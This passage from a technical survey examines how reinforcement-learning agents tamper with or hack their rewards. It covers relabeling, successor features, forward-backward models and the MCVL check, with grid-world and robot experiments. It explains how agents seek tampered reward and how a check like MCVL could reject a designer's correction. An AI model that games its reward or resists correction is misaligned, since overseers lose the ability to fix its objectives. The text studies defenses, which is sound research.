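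PPO has another source of lag because it compares outcomes with a learned value estimate. Suppose that estimate is still 9 for the start and 10 for the state after the press. In a one-step comparison, pressing appears as good as expected, since $0.9 \times 10 - 9 = 0$, while taking the diamond appears 8 points worse than expected. The first updates would therefore push the policy away from the diamond, even though every reward in the batch was correct. As in Q-learning, the value estimate first has to adjust to the correct rewards.

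### Reward models that keep learning from observed rewards

Relabeling achieves nothing if the reward model trains on the same observed rewards it is supposed to replace. Once the agent has pressed the switch and taken the rock, the model learns to predict 10 for the rock, like the planners' reward predictors. The next relabeling writes 10 into every entry where the agent took the rock, and the value of pressing the switch climbs back toward 9. The result may be worse than ordinary Q-learning, because the model can generalize the higher reward to rocks the agent collected elsewhere without tampering. For this reason, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model when they tested relabeled rewards without any other safeguard (a later section gives the results).

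A reward model trained on human comparisons is safer in this respect, as long as the agent can't influence the comparisons. But observed reward can still reach the model through its inputs. Ibarz and colleagues blacked out the on-screen score so the reward model could not learn to read it.

Tampering with the task's reward can also affect the stored rewards through the labels. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments and in *B-Pref*, the teacher was a program that compared clips by the task's own reward, which makes experiments cheap and repeatable. But if the agent had found a way to alter that reward, the program would have labeled the clips in which it did so as better. The reward model would then have learned to give those clips higher rewards and written those rewards into the buffer.

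## Learning a separate value function for each part of the reward

After relabeling, a Q-learner still needs time to relearn its values, because each Q-value combines a prediction of what will happen with the reward for it. A learner can avoid this delay by storing only the predictions and applying the rewards when it chooses an action. Everitt and colleagues built a model-free current-reward agent this way in 2019.

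### One value function for rocks and one for diamonds

The agent acted in the grid with movable words described earlier. It learned two value functions, $V_{\text{diamond}}$ for the number of diamonds in the goal area and $V_{\text{rock}}$ for the number of rocks. The current reward parameter determined which one it maximized, initially $V_{\text{diamond}}$. Pushing the reward word puts no diamonds in the goal area, so the agent had no reason to push it. If it did so by accident, it would maximize $V_{\text{rock}}$ from its next choice on.

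These value functions are trained on counts instead of rewards, so a change in the reward parameter doesn't make them outdated. A rock in the goal area counts as one rock whether the agent is currently rewarded or penalized for it.

This agent collected less reward than a standard agent but did much better at collecting diamonds, because it didn't tamper. The published information is too limited to repeat the experiment exactly. The post about the experiment presents the results only as plots and omits the learning algorithm, the number of runs and the training settings. The accompanying paper by Everitt and Hutter discusses only model-based agents. The post links to code for the environment in the *AI Safety Gridworlds* collection, but the collection contains no learning agents, and its version of the environment has the parameter tiles instead of the movable words.

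The code does show how much an agent could gain by tampering. In the larger of its two grids, an agent could flip the rock tile and fill the four goal tiles with the diamond and all three rocks. It would then get a reward of 4 per step, compared with 1 for the diamond alone. The performance score, which the agent never receives, would be 1 − 3 = −2 for the full goal area.

With these tiles, the reward can depend on both counts at once, so the agent can't just choose between two value functions. Adding them together can also give the wrong value. In the switch example, suppose one Q-learner learns to collect as many diamonds as possible and another does the same for rocks. The first values pressing at 0.9 diamonds and the second at 0.9 rocks. With the rewards that apply after the press, the weighted sum is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.9$, but the agent can take only one of the two objects,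 and its best plan is worth 9. With the original rewards, the sum is 0, although pressing and then taking the diamond is worth 0.9. To combine the counts correctly, the agent needs predictions that all assume the same later behavior.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that makes such predictions. It describes each outcome by a list of numbers, the features $\phi$, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

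$$R = \phi \cdot w = \phi_1 w_1 + \phi_2 w_2 + \dots$$

In the switch example, the features could be the numbers of diamonds and rocks the agent has just taken, so taking a diamond has the features (1, 0), taking a rock has (0, 1), and pressing the switch has (0, 0). The weights $w$ serve as the reward parameter. They are (1, −1) before the press and (1, 10) after it.

Substituting this reward into the definition of a Q-value gives

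$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, \phi_{t+1+i} \cdot w\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, \phi_{t+1+i}\right] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

where the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ and then follows the policy $\pi$. The vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ contains the successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. The weights can move outside the expectation only because the same $w$ scores every step, which is also how a current-reward agent scores outcomes. A standard agent would need different weights for the steps after a change, and the formula would no longer hold.

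The agent can learn $\psi$ by temporal-difference learning, with the features in place of the reward:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) \leftarrow \psi^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\left[\phi + \gamma\, \psi^\pi(s', \pi(s')) - \psi^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

This rule uses neither the observed reward nor the weights, so an agent that takes a tampered rock learns only that it took a rock.

Barreto and colleagues describe the method as an extension of Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts how often each state will occur under a fixed policy. They also relate it to the general value functions of Richard Sutton and colleagues, which predict the discounted total of any chosen signal, not only reward. Each component of $\psi$ is a general value function, as are $V_{\text{diamond}}$ and $V_{\text{rock}}$.

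### Choosing with several policies

One vector $\psi$ describes the results of one policy, so the agent usually keeps a library of policies, each with its own successor features. To act, it scores every action under every policy with the current weights and takes the action with the highest score:

$$\arg\max_a\, \max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. They proved that the resulting behavior is at least as good as every policy in the library if the predictions are exact. If the predicted values are off by at most $\epsilon$, the behavior's value falls short of that of the best policy in the library by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $20\epsilon$ with a discount factor of 0.9.

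Suppose the library for the switch example holds a diamond policy, which always takes a diamond, and a rock policy, which presses the switch and takes the rock.

| Action | $\psi$ under the diamond policy | $\psi$ under the rock policy | Best score with weights (1, −1) | Best score with weights (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: diamond | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| At the start: press | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 9 |
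| After the press: diamond | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| After the press: rock | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 | 10 |

At the start the weights are (1, −1), so the agent takes the diamond. If it presses the switch by accident, the weights become (1, 10) and it takes the rock. If the designer restored the original weights before the agent took the rock, it would take the diamond instead, without further learning. The Q-learner in the previous section needed three sweeps through its relabeled buffer to prefer the diamond after the press and seven to stop pressing.

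The agent still has to learn the predictions once. Before it has any experience of taking a rock, its prediction for that action is just the initial value, and multiplying by −1 won't correct it.

Generalized policy improvement can also lead to behavior that no policy in the library produces. Suppose the library holds only the rock policy. If the weights are (1, −1) after the press, the agent takes the diamond, because the diamond scores 1 and the rock scores −1. But at the start, this agent scores pressing at −0.9 instead of 0.9, because it has no prediction in which it presses and then takes the diamond.

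### What the predictions assume about later behavior

The score of 0.9 for pressing is calculated as if the agent will go on to take a diamond, although the changed weights will lead it to the rock. An agent that chooses this way is therefore TI-ignoring. On the earlier section's short path across the switch, Barreto and colleagues' theorem would give a lower bound of 0.9 on the return by the original weights, but the agent would end up with −0.9. The bound fails because the theorem holds for one set of weights, and here the weights change along the way.

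*Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026), which studies teams of agents, notes that the method assumes fixed environment dynamics and a single decision maker. An agent whose reward function can change fits the second assumption poorly even when it acts alone, because its later choices serve a different objective, as another agent's would. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the first assumption and derives a bound showing how performance worsens as the dynamics move away from those the agent learned under. This result would matter if tampering also changed how the world responds to the agent, in a way that the state doesn't record.

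A designer can get the TI-considering value by training $\psi$ on the actions the agent actually takes, as empirical Sarsa does. The prediction for pressing is then (0, 0.9), which is worth −0.9 under the original weights. Averaging the feature totals in recorded trajectories has the same effect. Everitt and colleagues don't say which later actions their two value functions assumed, so their agent could have been either type.

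A library may also lack a good policy for the new weights. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that successor features make it quick to evaluate known policies under a new reward but don't directly supply the best policy for it. Barreto and colleagues bound the loss when the agent has the best policies for some other weights $w_j$ and now faces $w$:

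$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest length of a feature vector. The bound is useful for small changes in the reward. In the switch example, the two sets of weights are 11 apart, so an agent with exact predictions and only the best policy for (1, 10) could lose up to $20 \times 11 = 220$ under (1, −1). But returns there range only from −0.9 to 1, so the bound excludes nothing.

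### What the features can express

If the designer wanted a diamond in the goal area only when no rock was there, no pair of weights on the two counts could express it. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version that allows any reward based on the features. For each possible combination of features, it predicts the discounted frequency $\xi$ with which that combination will occur. The value is then

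$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{\phi} \xi^\pi(s,a,\phi)\, R(\phi)$$

In the larger rocks-and-diamonds grid, the goal area can contain zero or one diamond and zero to three rocks, which makes eight combinations. The number grows quickly as the designer adds features.

Barreto and colleagues argue that the linear form can represent any reward function, since the reward itself can be one of the features. For a current-reward agent, this would defeat the purpose if the feature were the observed reward, because the corresponding part of $\psi$ would be an ordinary value function, which gives pressing a value of 9. A later paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), shows that some performance guarantees hold even for rewards that the features can't represent exactly.

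A correction can also require a feature that the designer left out. If users complain that the agent breaks vases and no feature counts broken vases, a new weight has nothing to multiply. The designer has to add a feature and train the agent to predict it, so that part of the correction is delayed until the agent has learned. The agent can keep its predictions for diamonds and rocks, but it may also need new policies that avoid vases.

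Most of these methods also learn from rewards. In Barreto and colleagues' main experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, picking up objects of three classes on its way to a goal. After every 20,000 transitions, each class received a new reward between −1 and 1, for 250 tasks in total. The successor-feature agents earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. But they estimated the weights from the rewards they received, and some also learned their features from earlier tasks.

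Fitting the weights to observed rewards brings back the incentive to tamper, as it does for any reward model. A current-reward agent must instead read the weights from the current reward parameter. If it learns its features, the designer must keep observed rewards out of the feature training too.

Even with the right weights, the agent can gain by tampering with the features. If a program counts diamonds in a camera image, a fake diamond raises the count, and the update for $\psi$ is the same as for a real diamond. The same happens if the agent rewrites the counting program. The learning rule uses the features but not the weights, so the designer has to assume the agent might corrupt whatever computes the features. The hidden score in *AI Safety Gridworlds* avoids this problem because it uses the true positions of the objects.

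### Value functions with the reward parameter as an input

The separate values $Q(s,a;\theta)$ from the previous section don't require the designer to choose features, and a single network can estimate them for every reward parameter $\theta$. Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced the general form in 2015 as universal value function approximators, which take a description of a goal as an extra input. A current-reward version would train on the target

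$$R(s';\theta) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta)$$

for many values of $\theta$.

The parameter must be the same in both terms, even if the transition changed it. If both terms use the original $\theta$, the target for pressing is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. If the second term instead uses the changed parameter from $s'$, the target is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. A programmer could easily make this mistake, because the parameter is part of the world's state.

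When the parameter changes, the designer only has to change the input. In rocks-and-diamonds, each of the two parameters is −1 or +1, so the agent can train on all four combinations. With a continuous range of rewards, it can train only on samples and has to rely on the network to generalize. Universal successor feature approximators combine the two approaches. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* describes them as giving the network one input for the policy it evaluates and another for the task.

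Barreto and colleagues note that an agent facing a new task could in principle work out the weights from its observations before receiving any rewards. A current-reward agent does this when it reads the parameter tiles.

### Forward-backward representations

Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to prepare an agent for any reward function before the designer specifies one. The agent first learns from transitions without rewards. Once it has the reward function, it should act well without further training or planning. Researchers often call the trained system a behavioral foundation model.

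Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced one such method in 2021. It begins with the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s^+)$, the expected discounted number of visits to a state $s^+$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. This is a successor feature for every state, which would be far too many to store, so the method learns two smaller functions whose product approximates it:

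$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+) \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s^+)\, \rho(s^+)$$

The forward function $F$ describes where an action leads, the backward function $B$ describes the state the agent might reach, and $\rho(s^+)$ is how often that state occurs in the training data. The vector $z$ stands for a task, and each $z$ has its own policy $\pi_z$. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the two formulas the agent needs when it receives a reward function $r$:

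$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\,[\,B(s)\, r(s)\,] \qquad\qquad Q^*_r(s,a) = F(s,a,z_r) \cdot z_r$$

The expression on the left condenses the reward function into a task vector by averaging over sampled states. The one on the right gives the value of each action under the best policy for that reward, if the factorization is exact.

A current-reward agent would use $R(\cdot\,;\Theta_k)$ as $r$. In the switch example, $B$ can have one coordinate for the diamond and one for the rock, scaled so that $z_r$ is (1, −1) or (1, 10). For (1, −1), the best policy after a press takes the diamond, so $F(\text{start}, \text{press}, z)$ is (0.9, 0) and pressing is worth 0.9. For (1, 10), the best policy takes the rock, so $F$ is (0, 0.9) and pressing is worth 9. The method therefore gives the same values as the library but selects the policy itself. It is TI-ignoring because it assumes all later choices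 will follow the policy for the same $z$.

Two projects applied such models to humanoid bodies. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that its model could optimize new rewards without retraining and was competitive with methods trained for one task. *BFM-Zero* (2025) used a single model to control a real Unitree G1 robot. The researchers could specify a walking speed, a wrist height or a crouch by writing a simple reward function. When they added together the rewards for walking backward and raising the arms, the robot did both.

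Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach showed in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. With fewer, some reward functions lead to arbitrarily large errors in the values. They also found that training may not converge, because the representation and the policies depend on each other. Their simpler version learns a representation only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. It performed 24% better on average across ten control domains.

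Many behavioral foundation models find the task vector $z$ by least squares, choosing the one whose predicted rewards are closest to the given rewards across the sampled states. Suppose a model has a single coordinate and represents diamonds and rocks identically. If diamonds are worth +1, rocks are worth −1, and the data contain nine diamonds for every rock, the best fit predicts a reward of 0.8 for both. The agent then acts as if rocks were rewarded, even though the reward function it queried penalizes them.

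Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, tried to reduce such errors. Their method adjusts the least-squares solution to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states, while keeping the predicted rewards close to the original fit. It improved results on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks with frequent rewards. With forward-backward representations, it raised the success rate from 77.5% to 88.8% in one maze but lowered it from 51.5% to 45.7% in another.

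Rare states are a particular concern for a current-reward agent because the training data may contain few examples of tampering. According to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the quality of a forward-backward representation depends on its dimension and on how well the data cover the environment. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that training on a fixed dataset can also produce errors for actions outside that dataset.

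The agent's incentive to tamper also depends on where the reward samples come from. The designer can take states from the training data and score them with the current reward function. Some methods instead collect rewards by acting. Tu and colleagues describe one, OpTI-BFM, that estimates the reward function from observed rewards and picks task vectors optimistically. An agent using it would have the same incentive to tamper as one that fits its weights to observed rewards.

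### The missing test against tampering

Researchers built successor features, reward-conditioned values and forward-backward representations to transfer what an agent has learned to new tasks. In their experiments, a person or a schedule changes the reward, and the agent has no influence over the change. Apart from the 2019 rocks-and-diamonds experiment, no published work appears to test any of these methods on an agent that can change its own reward function. The closest work may be *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which also relies on linear rewards and discounted feature totals. It deals with reward functions that imperfectly match the intended reward, and scoring by the current reward function doesn't correct that mismatch.

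Barreto and colleagues' four rooms could become such a test with the addition of one object that changes the rewards for the three classes whenever the agent picks it up. An agent that reads its weights from the current reward parameter should then pick up that object only if it is on the way, while an agent that estimates its weights from observed rewards might learn to seek it out.

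## Screening new experience by the agent's current value estimates

Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), introduced by Opryshko and colleagues, controls which transitions a learner may train on and leaves the observed rewards unchanged. The methods in the last two sections instead change the training rewards or keep reward out of the learner's predictions. MCVL treats each new transition as a possible modification of the agent. When a reward is surprising, MCVL predicts how the agent would behave after learning from it, then scores that behavior by the agent's current value estimates. The experiments also include a simpler agent that trains on the outputs of a frozen reward model, which is the most direct published test of whether scoring by a fixed reward function prevents tampering.

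### The check, step by step

MCVL can run on top of any off-policy learner that estimates values. Besides its Q-values, the agent keeps a reward model $\hat R(s,a)$ that predicts the reward for an action in a state. Both learn from the observed rewards in the replay buffer, so they stay reliable only while the buffer is free of tampered rewards. The designer therefore fills the buffer at first with clean transitions, collected where no tampering occurred, and trains both estimates on them. After that, MCVL handles each new transition as follows:

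1. Compare the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they differ by less than a threshold, store the transition and skip the other steps.
2. Make two copies of the learner. Train one on the buffer alone and the other on the buffer plus the new transition, with the same number of updates.
3. Run both copies' policies in a model of the world from the same starting states, and score the results with the agent's current reward model and Q-values.
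4. If the copy that trained on the new transition scores at least as high as the other, store the transition. Otherwise, discard it and start a new episode.

The real learner then does an ordinary training step on the buffer. The copies don't affect it.

The score of a simulated trajectory of $n$ steps has the same form as a planner's score with a value estimate at the end:

$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\, \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n\, Q(s_n,a_n)$$

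MCVL averages this over several rollouts to get a policy's score $\hat J(\pi)$. It stores a new transition only if $\hat J(\pi^+) \ge \hat J(\pi^0)$, where $\pi^+$ is the policy that learned from the transition and $\pi^0$ is the one that didn't.

An early version trained only one copy and compared it with the agent's current policy. The copy sometimes scored higher because its extra training had made it better at the task, which hid the harm from the new transition. Training the second copy for the same time removes that advantage.

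### The switch example under the check

The outcome depends on the clean data. Suppose these data come from a version of the switch example in which pressing the switch opens the second state but does not change the rewards. The reward model then learns that a diamond is worth 1 and a rock −1.

In the real version, the agent presses the switch by accident. The press gives a reward of 0, as predicted, so MCVL stores the transition without a check. The agent then takes the rock and receives 10 instead of the predicted −1, which triggers a check. The copy trained without this transition takes the diamond at once, for a score of 1. The copy trained with it learns to press the switch and take the rock, which the current reward model scores at $0.9 \times (-1) = -0.9$. MCVL therefore discards the transition and never trains the Q-values or the reward model on the reward of 10.

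If the designer had collected the clean data by removing the switch, the data would contain no rocks, and the reward model's prediction for a rock could be anything. MCVL would still reject the transition if the prediction were 0, because the tampering copy would score 0. With any prediction above about 1.11, the tampering copy would score more than 1, and MCVL would add the tampered reward to the buffer.

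A TI-considering planner also gives pressing the switch a value of −0.9. MCVL and the planner both predict what a changed agent will do and judge it by the current reward function, so MCVL should resist correction as the planner does. Suppose the agent wrongly learned from the clean data that a rock is worth 10, and the designer corrects the reward function so that the next rock gives −1. If a rock and a diamond are both within reach, a copy that learned the corrected reward would take the diamond, which scores 1 by the agent's current estimates, while the other copy would keep taking rocks, which score 10. MCVL would therefore reject the correction each time the agent took a rock. Opryshko and colleagues didn't test such a correction, but they warn that poor initial estimates can entrench bad preferences.

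### Why one update is not enough

Comparing the agent's policy just before and just after each training update would take less compute. Opryshko and colleagues tried this check in one of their grid worlds and found that it didn't reliably prevent hacking.

In the switch example, suppose the rock's reward of 10 enters training. Each update moves both the rock's Q-value and the reward model's prediction for it a tenth of the way toward 10. For simplicity, assume the value of pressing the switch adjusts immediately. The first update raises both from −1 to 0.1, and the agent still takes the diamond at the start, so the update passes the check. The second raises them to 1.09, which makes pressing worth about 0.98, slightly less than the 1 for taking the diamond immediately. The third raises them to about 2, and the agent now prefers to press. The updated reward model scores this new policy at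 $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, compared with 1 for the old one, so this change also passes the check.

By the time the policy changes, the Q-values already favor tampering and the reward model has been learning from the same tampered reward. MCVL avoids this by letting a copy learn the full effect of the transition while the estimates used to evaluate that effect stay fixed.

The copy needs enough training for its behavior to change. With too few updates, MCVL missed some harmful transitions, so it slowed the learning of the hack but didn't stop it. More updates make the two policies easier to tell apart without making the scores noisier, because the noise depends on the number and length of the rollouts. When the rollouts were much too short, a policy that stayed in place and collected tampered reward could outscore one that had to cross several low-reward states to reach its goal.

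### What the guarantee covers

The theory assumes that the score $\hat J$ of each compared policy is within $\epsilon$ of its true expected return under the intended reward. In the worst case, the score of the harmful policy is $\epsilon$ too high and the score of the other policy is $\epsilon$ too low. MCVL therefore rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. By the same reasoning, it never rejects one that would raise the true return by more than $2\epsilon$.

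The error in the score has two sources. If $\epsilon_R$ is the reward model's largest error for any state and action, and $\epsilon_Q$ is the largest error in the Q-values, then

$$\epsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n\,\epsilon_Q$$

provided that the rollouts use the true dynamics and MCVL averages over enough of them. In most of the grid worlds, the discount factor was 0.95 and each rollout lasted 30 steps. With a reward-model error of 0.05 and a value error of 1, the bound is

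$$15.7 \times 0.05 + 0.215 \times 1 \approx 1$$

so MCVL is guaranteed to reject only transitions that would lower the true return by more than about 2. Rewards in these grids range from −1 to 1, which puts returns between −20 and 20, so a loss of 2 is a twentieth of the full range.

Longer rollouts help when the error in the Q-values, $\epsilon_Q$, is greater than $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. In the calculation above the two are equal, so rollout length makes no difference. If $\epsilon_Q$ were 5, the guarantee would begin at a loss of 9.6 with one-step rollouts and 3.7 with 30-step rollouts. Opryshko and colleagues expect the Q-values to be the less accurate part in practice, because the Q-values were never trained on the behavior of the two copies.

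The bound is nearly useless if the reward model is badly wrong about even one state. A model that was never trained on a rock might predict 0 for it instead of −1. With that error of 1, the guarantee would cover only losses above about 32. Actual checks should do better than the bound suggests, because they score both policies with the same estimates from the same starting states, so many errors cancel. But the designer can't measure $\epsilon$ directly, because the intended reward is unobserved. The guarantee also applies to one transition at a time, so the losses from many accepted transitions could add up to more than $2\epsilon$.

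### Seven ways to earn the wrong reward

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid worlds and three simulated robots. They use the term "reward hacking" for any learning update that raises the expected observed return while lowering the expected intended return, so the term covers more than tampering.

| Task | Source of unintended reward | Clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | a faulty cell pays +5, but collecting it repeatedly pushes the box the wrong way | version without the cell |
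| Absent Supervisor | a forbidden shortcut costs nothing when the supervisor is away, which is half the time | version with the supervisor always there |
| Tomato Watering | a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | version without the bucket |
| Rocks and Diamonds | a switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 | version without the switch |
| Reacher | a robot arm earns +50 for keeping its tip in one small region for 15 steps | random actions |
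| Ant | a four-legged robot earns a bonus for hard impacts at high speed | random actions |
| HalfCheetah | a two-legged runner earns a bonus for lowering its front tip at high speed | random actions |

Rocks and Diamonds is the clearest case of reward function tampering and uses the same rewards as the switch example. The hidden region in Reacher represents a button that a robot could hold down to tamper with its reward function. The bucket in Tomato Watering is an example of input tampering, and the bonuses in Ant and HalfCheetah imitate sensors that fail under stress. Absent Supervisor involves a reward function that wrongly depends on whether the supervisor is present, not tampering.

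The robots needed no special clean version because random movements rarely meet the conditions for the bonus, though ordinary learning eventually does. In Reacher, the standard learner found the bonus whenever the arm's target lay inside the hidden region.

For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues built MCVL on double deep Q-learning, a variant of deep Q-learning that reduces the overestimation of values. For the robots, they built it on TD3, an off-policy method that learns a policy alongside its Q-values. They compared MCVL with the same learners without the check, an oracle trained on the intended reward, and a policy that stopped learning after the clean data. All agents started from the same pretrained networks and buffer, and each ran with ten random seeds per task.

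The standard learners hacked the reward in all seven tasks, while MCVL performed about as well as the oracle. Its average on HalfCheetah was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. In three of the grid worlds, it reached good performance sooner than the oracle. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that early training was easier because MCVL rejected transitions that would have sharply changed its behavior. The policy that had stopped learning did much worse than MCVL on the robot tasks, so keeping what the agent had learned from clean data doesn't fully explain MCVL's success there.

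On Ant, the standard learner pursued the bonus but received less observed reward than the oracle, which never got the bonus. Opryshko and colleagues think that seeking hard impacts kept the standard learner from learning to run stably. As with Metoyer's reset action, the learner pursued an easy source of reward instead of learning behavior that would have earned more.

Another version of Box Moving tested whether MCVL avoided hacking simply by rejecting everything unusual. In this version, the +5 was at the top, where collecting it didn't interfere with moving the box up. MCVL rejected nothing and learned the best policy.

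### Training on a frozen reward model

MCVL combines a reward model learned from clean data with a check on new transitions. To find out how much the check adds, Opryshko and colleagues removed it and froze the reward model after initial training. The agent then stored every transition and kept learning its policy and Q-values, using the frozen model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. This is the relabeling method from the earlier section with a fixed initial reward function.

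The frozen reward model matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks: Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah. The most relevant result is for Rocks and Diamonds. The agent could still flip the switch, and the environment still gave a reward of +10 for a rock, but the learner trained on the −1 that the model had learned from clean data, and it kept collecting diamonds. Reacher gives similar evidence with a simulated robot. In both tasks, scoring transitions by a fixed reward function prevented tampering without predicting their effects.

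In Absent Supervisor, nine of the ten runs with the frozen model ended below the worst oracle run, while MCVL stayed at the oracle's level. The frozen-model agent's observed reward was low too, so it hadn't simply found the unpunished shortcut. Opryshko and colleagues conclude that the frozen model didn't capture the intended reward accurately. It had learned only with the supervisor present, then had to score states without the supervisor. MCVL began with the same model but kept training it on the transitions it accepted, which may have corrected some of those errors.

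Querying the real reward program wouldn't have solved this task. The program doesn't penalize the shortcut when the supervisor is away, so a current-reward agent would take it. MCVL avoided the shortcut only because its reward model was trained on data from a setting in which the penalty always applied.

The frozen model also failed in Tomato Watering, where observed reward rose far above what the agent could have earned by watering, while the number of watered tomatoes fell. The comparison is unfair, as Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge, because MCVL had a world model that tracked the real tomatoes and the agent without the check did not use one.

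On Ant, the frozen model matched the oracle on average, but the agent collected about 2.7 times as much observed reward as MCVL did, and the frozen model's predicted return also rose. In one run, the policy exploited errors in the model until the model predicted a return far higher than the task allowed, while real performance collapsed. Ordinary training led the policy to exploit model errors here, just as a planner can when it searches rollouts for high scores.

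On the robots, the two methods differ less in how many runs finished below the worst oracle run. The frozen model had three such runs on Ant and three on HalfCheetah, while MCVL had two and one. With only ten runs each, these differences could easily be due to chance.

So only one task, Absent Supervisor, gives clear evidence for the check itself. If the designer has a reward function that stays accurate wherever the agent goes, training on its scores is simpler and avoids the check's overhead. MCVL is more useful when the reward model has to keep learning from observed rewards, because without the check it would soon learn the tampered ones too. Opryshko and colleagues expect the check to matter more in tasks where a small set of clean data can't capture the intended reward.

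### Simpler ways of filtering

A surprising reward isn't necessarily a sign of tampering. In Box Moving, Opryshko and colleagues tried discarding every transition whose reward differed from the predicted reward by more than the threshold. This also removed useful information about the task, and the agent never reached the best policy. Checking only the surprising transitions worked about as well as checking all of them and required less computation.

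This shortcut assumes that any hack raises the reward by more than the threshold, which was 0.05 in the grid worlds. Tampering that raised the reward in smaller steps could go unnoticed while the reward model gradually adapted to it. Setting the threshold to 0 would make MCVL check every transition, but this might not help if each small step was also harmless according to the current estimates.

Another variant kept the rejected transitions in the buffer and gave them large negative rewards to teach the agent to avoid them. This was less effective than discarding them, because the punishment carried over to the copies. When a similar transition arrived, the copy meant to show its effect already avoided the behavior, so the two policies looked alike and the check became less reliable.

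Discarding a transition can also cause later checks to miss reward hacking. If the agent hacks its reward again in the same episode, the buffer may hold no path from the start to the second hack. The copy then can't learn how to reach it, so its policy doesn't change and the transition passes the check. MCVL therefore starts a new episode after every rejection. Where that isn't possible, Opryshko and colleagues suggest returning the agent to a safe state or switching off learning until the episode ends.

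### Clean data, a world model and computing time

In Box Moving, MCVL needed only a little clean data to avoid hacking its reward. With no initial training, it hacked the reward just as the standard learner did, because it had nothing to compare the +5 with. Some runs avoided the hack after 100 initial training steps, and all ten did after 300, although most had not yet learned the best policy for the clean version.

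The clean data also have to resemble the situations the agent meets later. Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, which changed only what the agent saw, and MCVL detected harmful transitions less consistently. The predicted rewards had become inaccurate because the networks adapted poorly to the new observations. In another test, they removed two walls after the initial training, which opened a shorter safe route. The agent found a better policy but rejected hacking less reliably.

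The reward model can also learn a flaw from clean data. Opryshko and colleagues mention the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent learned to circle and collect boosts instead of following the track. If the reward model had learned to assign high reward to the boosts, MCVL would accept transitions that led to more circling, because it protects the agent's current estimates whether or not they match the designer's intentions.

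Although the underlying learners are model-free, the check needs a model of the world for its rollouts. The main experiments on six of the tasks used the environment itself as the model, so the predictions were perfect. In Tomato Watering, the researchers supplied a model that ignored the bucket's illusion, and MCVL prevented hacking only with that model. This is the same remedy as in the belief-based planner.

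Another Box Moving experiment replaced the environment with a small neural network trained on 50 episodes of random actions, and MCVL still matched the oracle. The model doesn't have to be very accurate, since both copies use it and only their ranking matters. It is still unknown whether a learned model would be good enough for the robots. A designer who has such a model and a reliable reward function could also build a current-reward planner, which wouldn't need the copies or the check.

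The starting point of the rollouts mattered in Rocks and Diamonds because the agent can't remove a rock from the goal area. When the rollouts began with a rock already there, both copies always received the same score, and a tie counts as acceptance. Opryshko and colleagues fixed this by starting the rollouts from the beginning of the episode. An agent that can't return to the beginning could keep a record of its starting states.

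Each check takes a lot of computation. For the robots, MCVL trained every copy for 10,000 updates and then ran 100 rollouts of each policy. On Ant and HalfCheetah, a rollout lasted a full episode of 1,000 steps, so the rollouts for each check took 200,000 simulated steps. The threshold kept the number of checks low enough for the method to remain practical.

| Task | Standard learner | With MCVL | Slowdown |
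|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 75 minutes | 135 minutes | 1.8 times |
| Ant | 68 minutes | 206 minutes | 3.0 times |
| HalfCheetah | 65 minutes | 272 minutes | 4.2 times |

The slowdown depends mainly on how often a surprising reward triggers a check. Noisy rewards could trigger many more checks, since the reward model can't predict the noise.

### Comparison with staying close to a safe policy

A common defense against reward hacking keeps the agent's behavior near that of a trusted policy. Laidlaw et al. (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure the distance between two policies by how differently they distribute their time over states and actions. The agent then maximizes

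$$F(\pi) = J(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{safe}})$$

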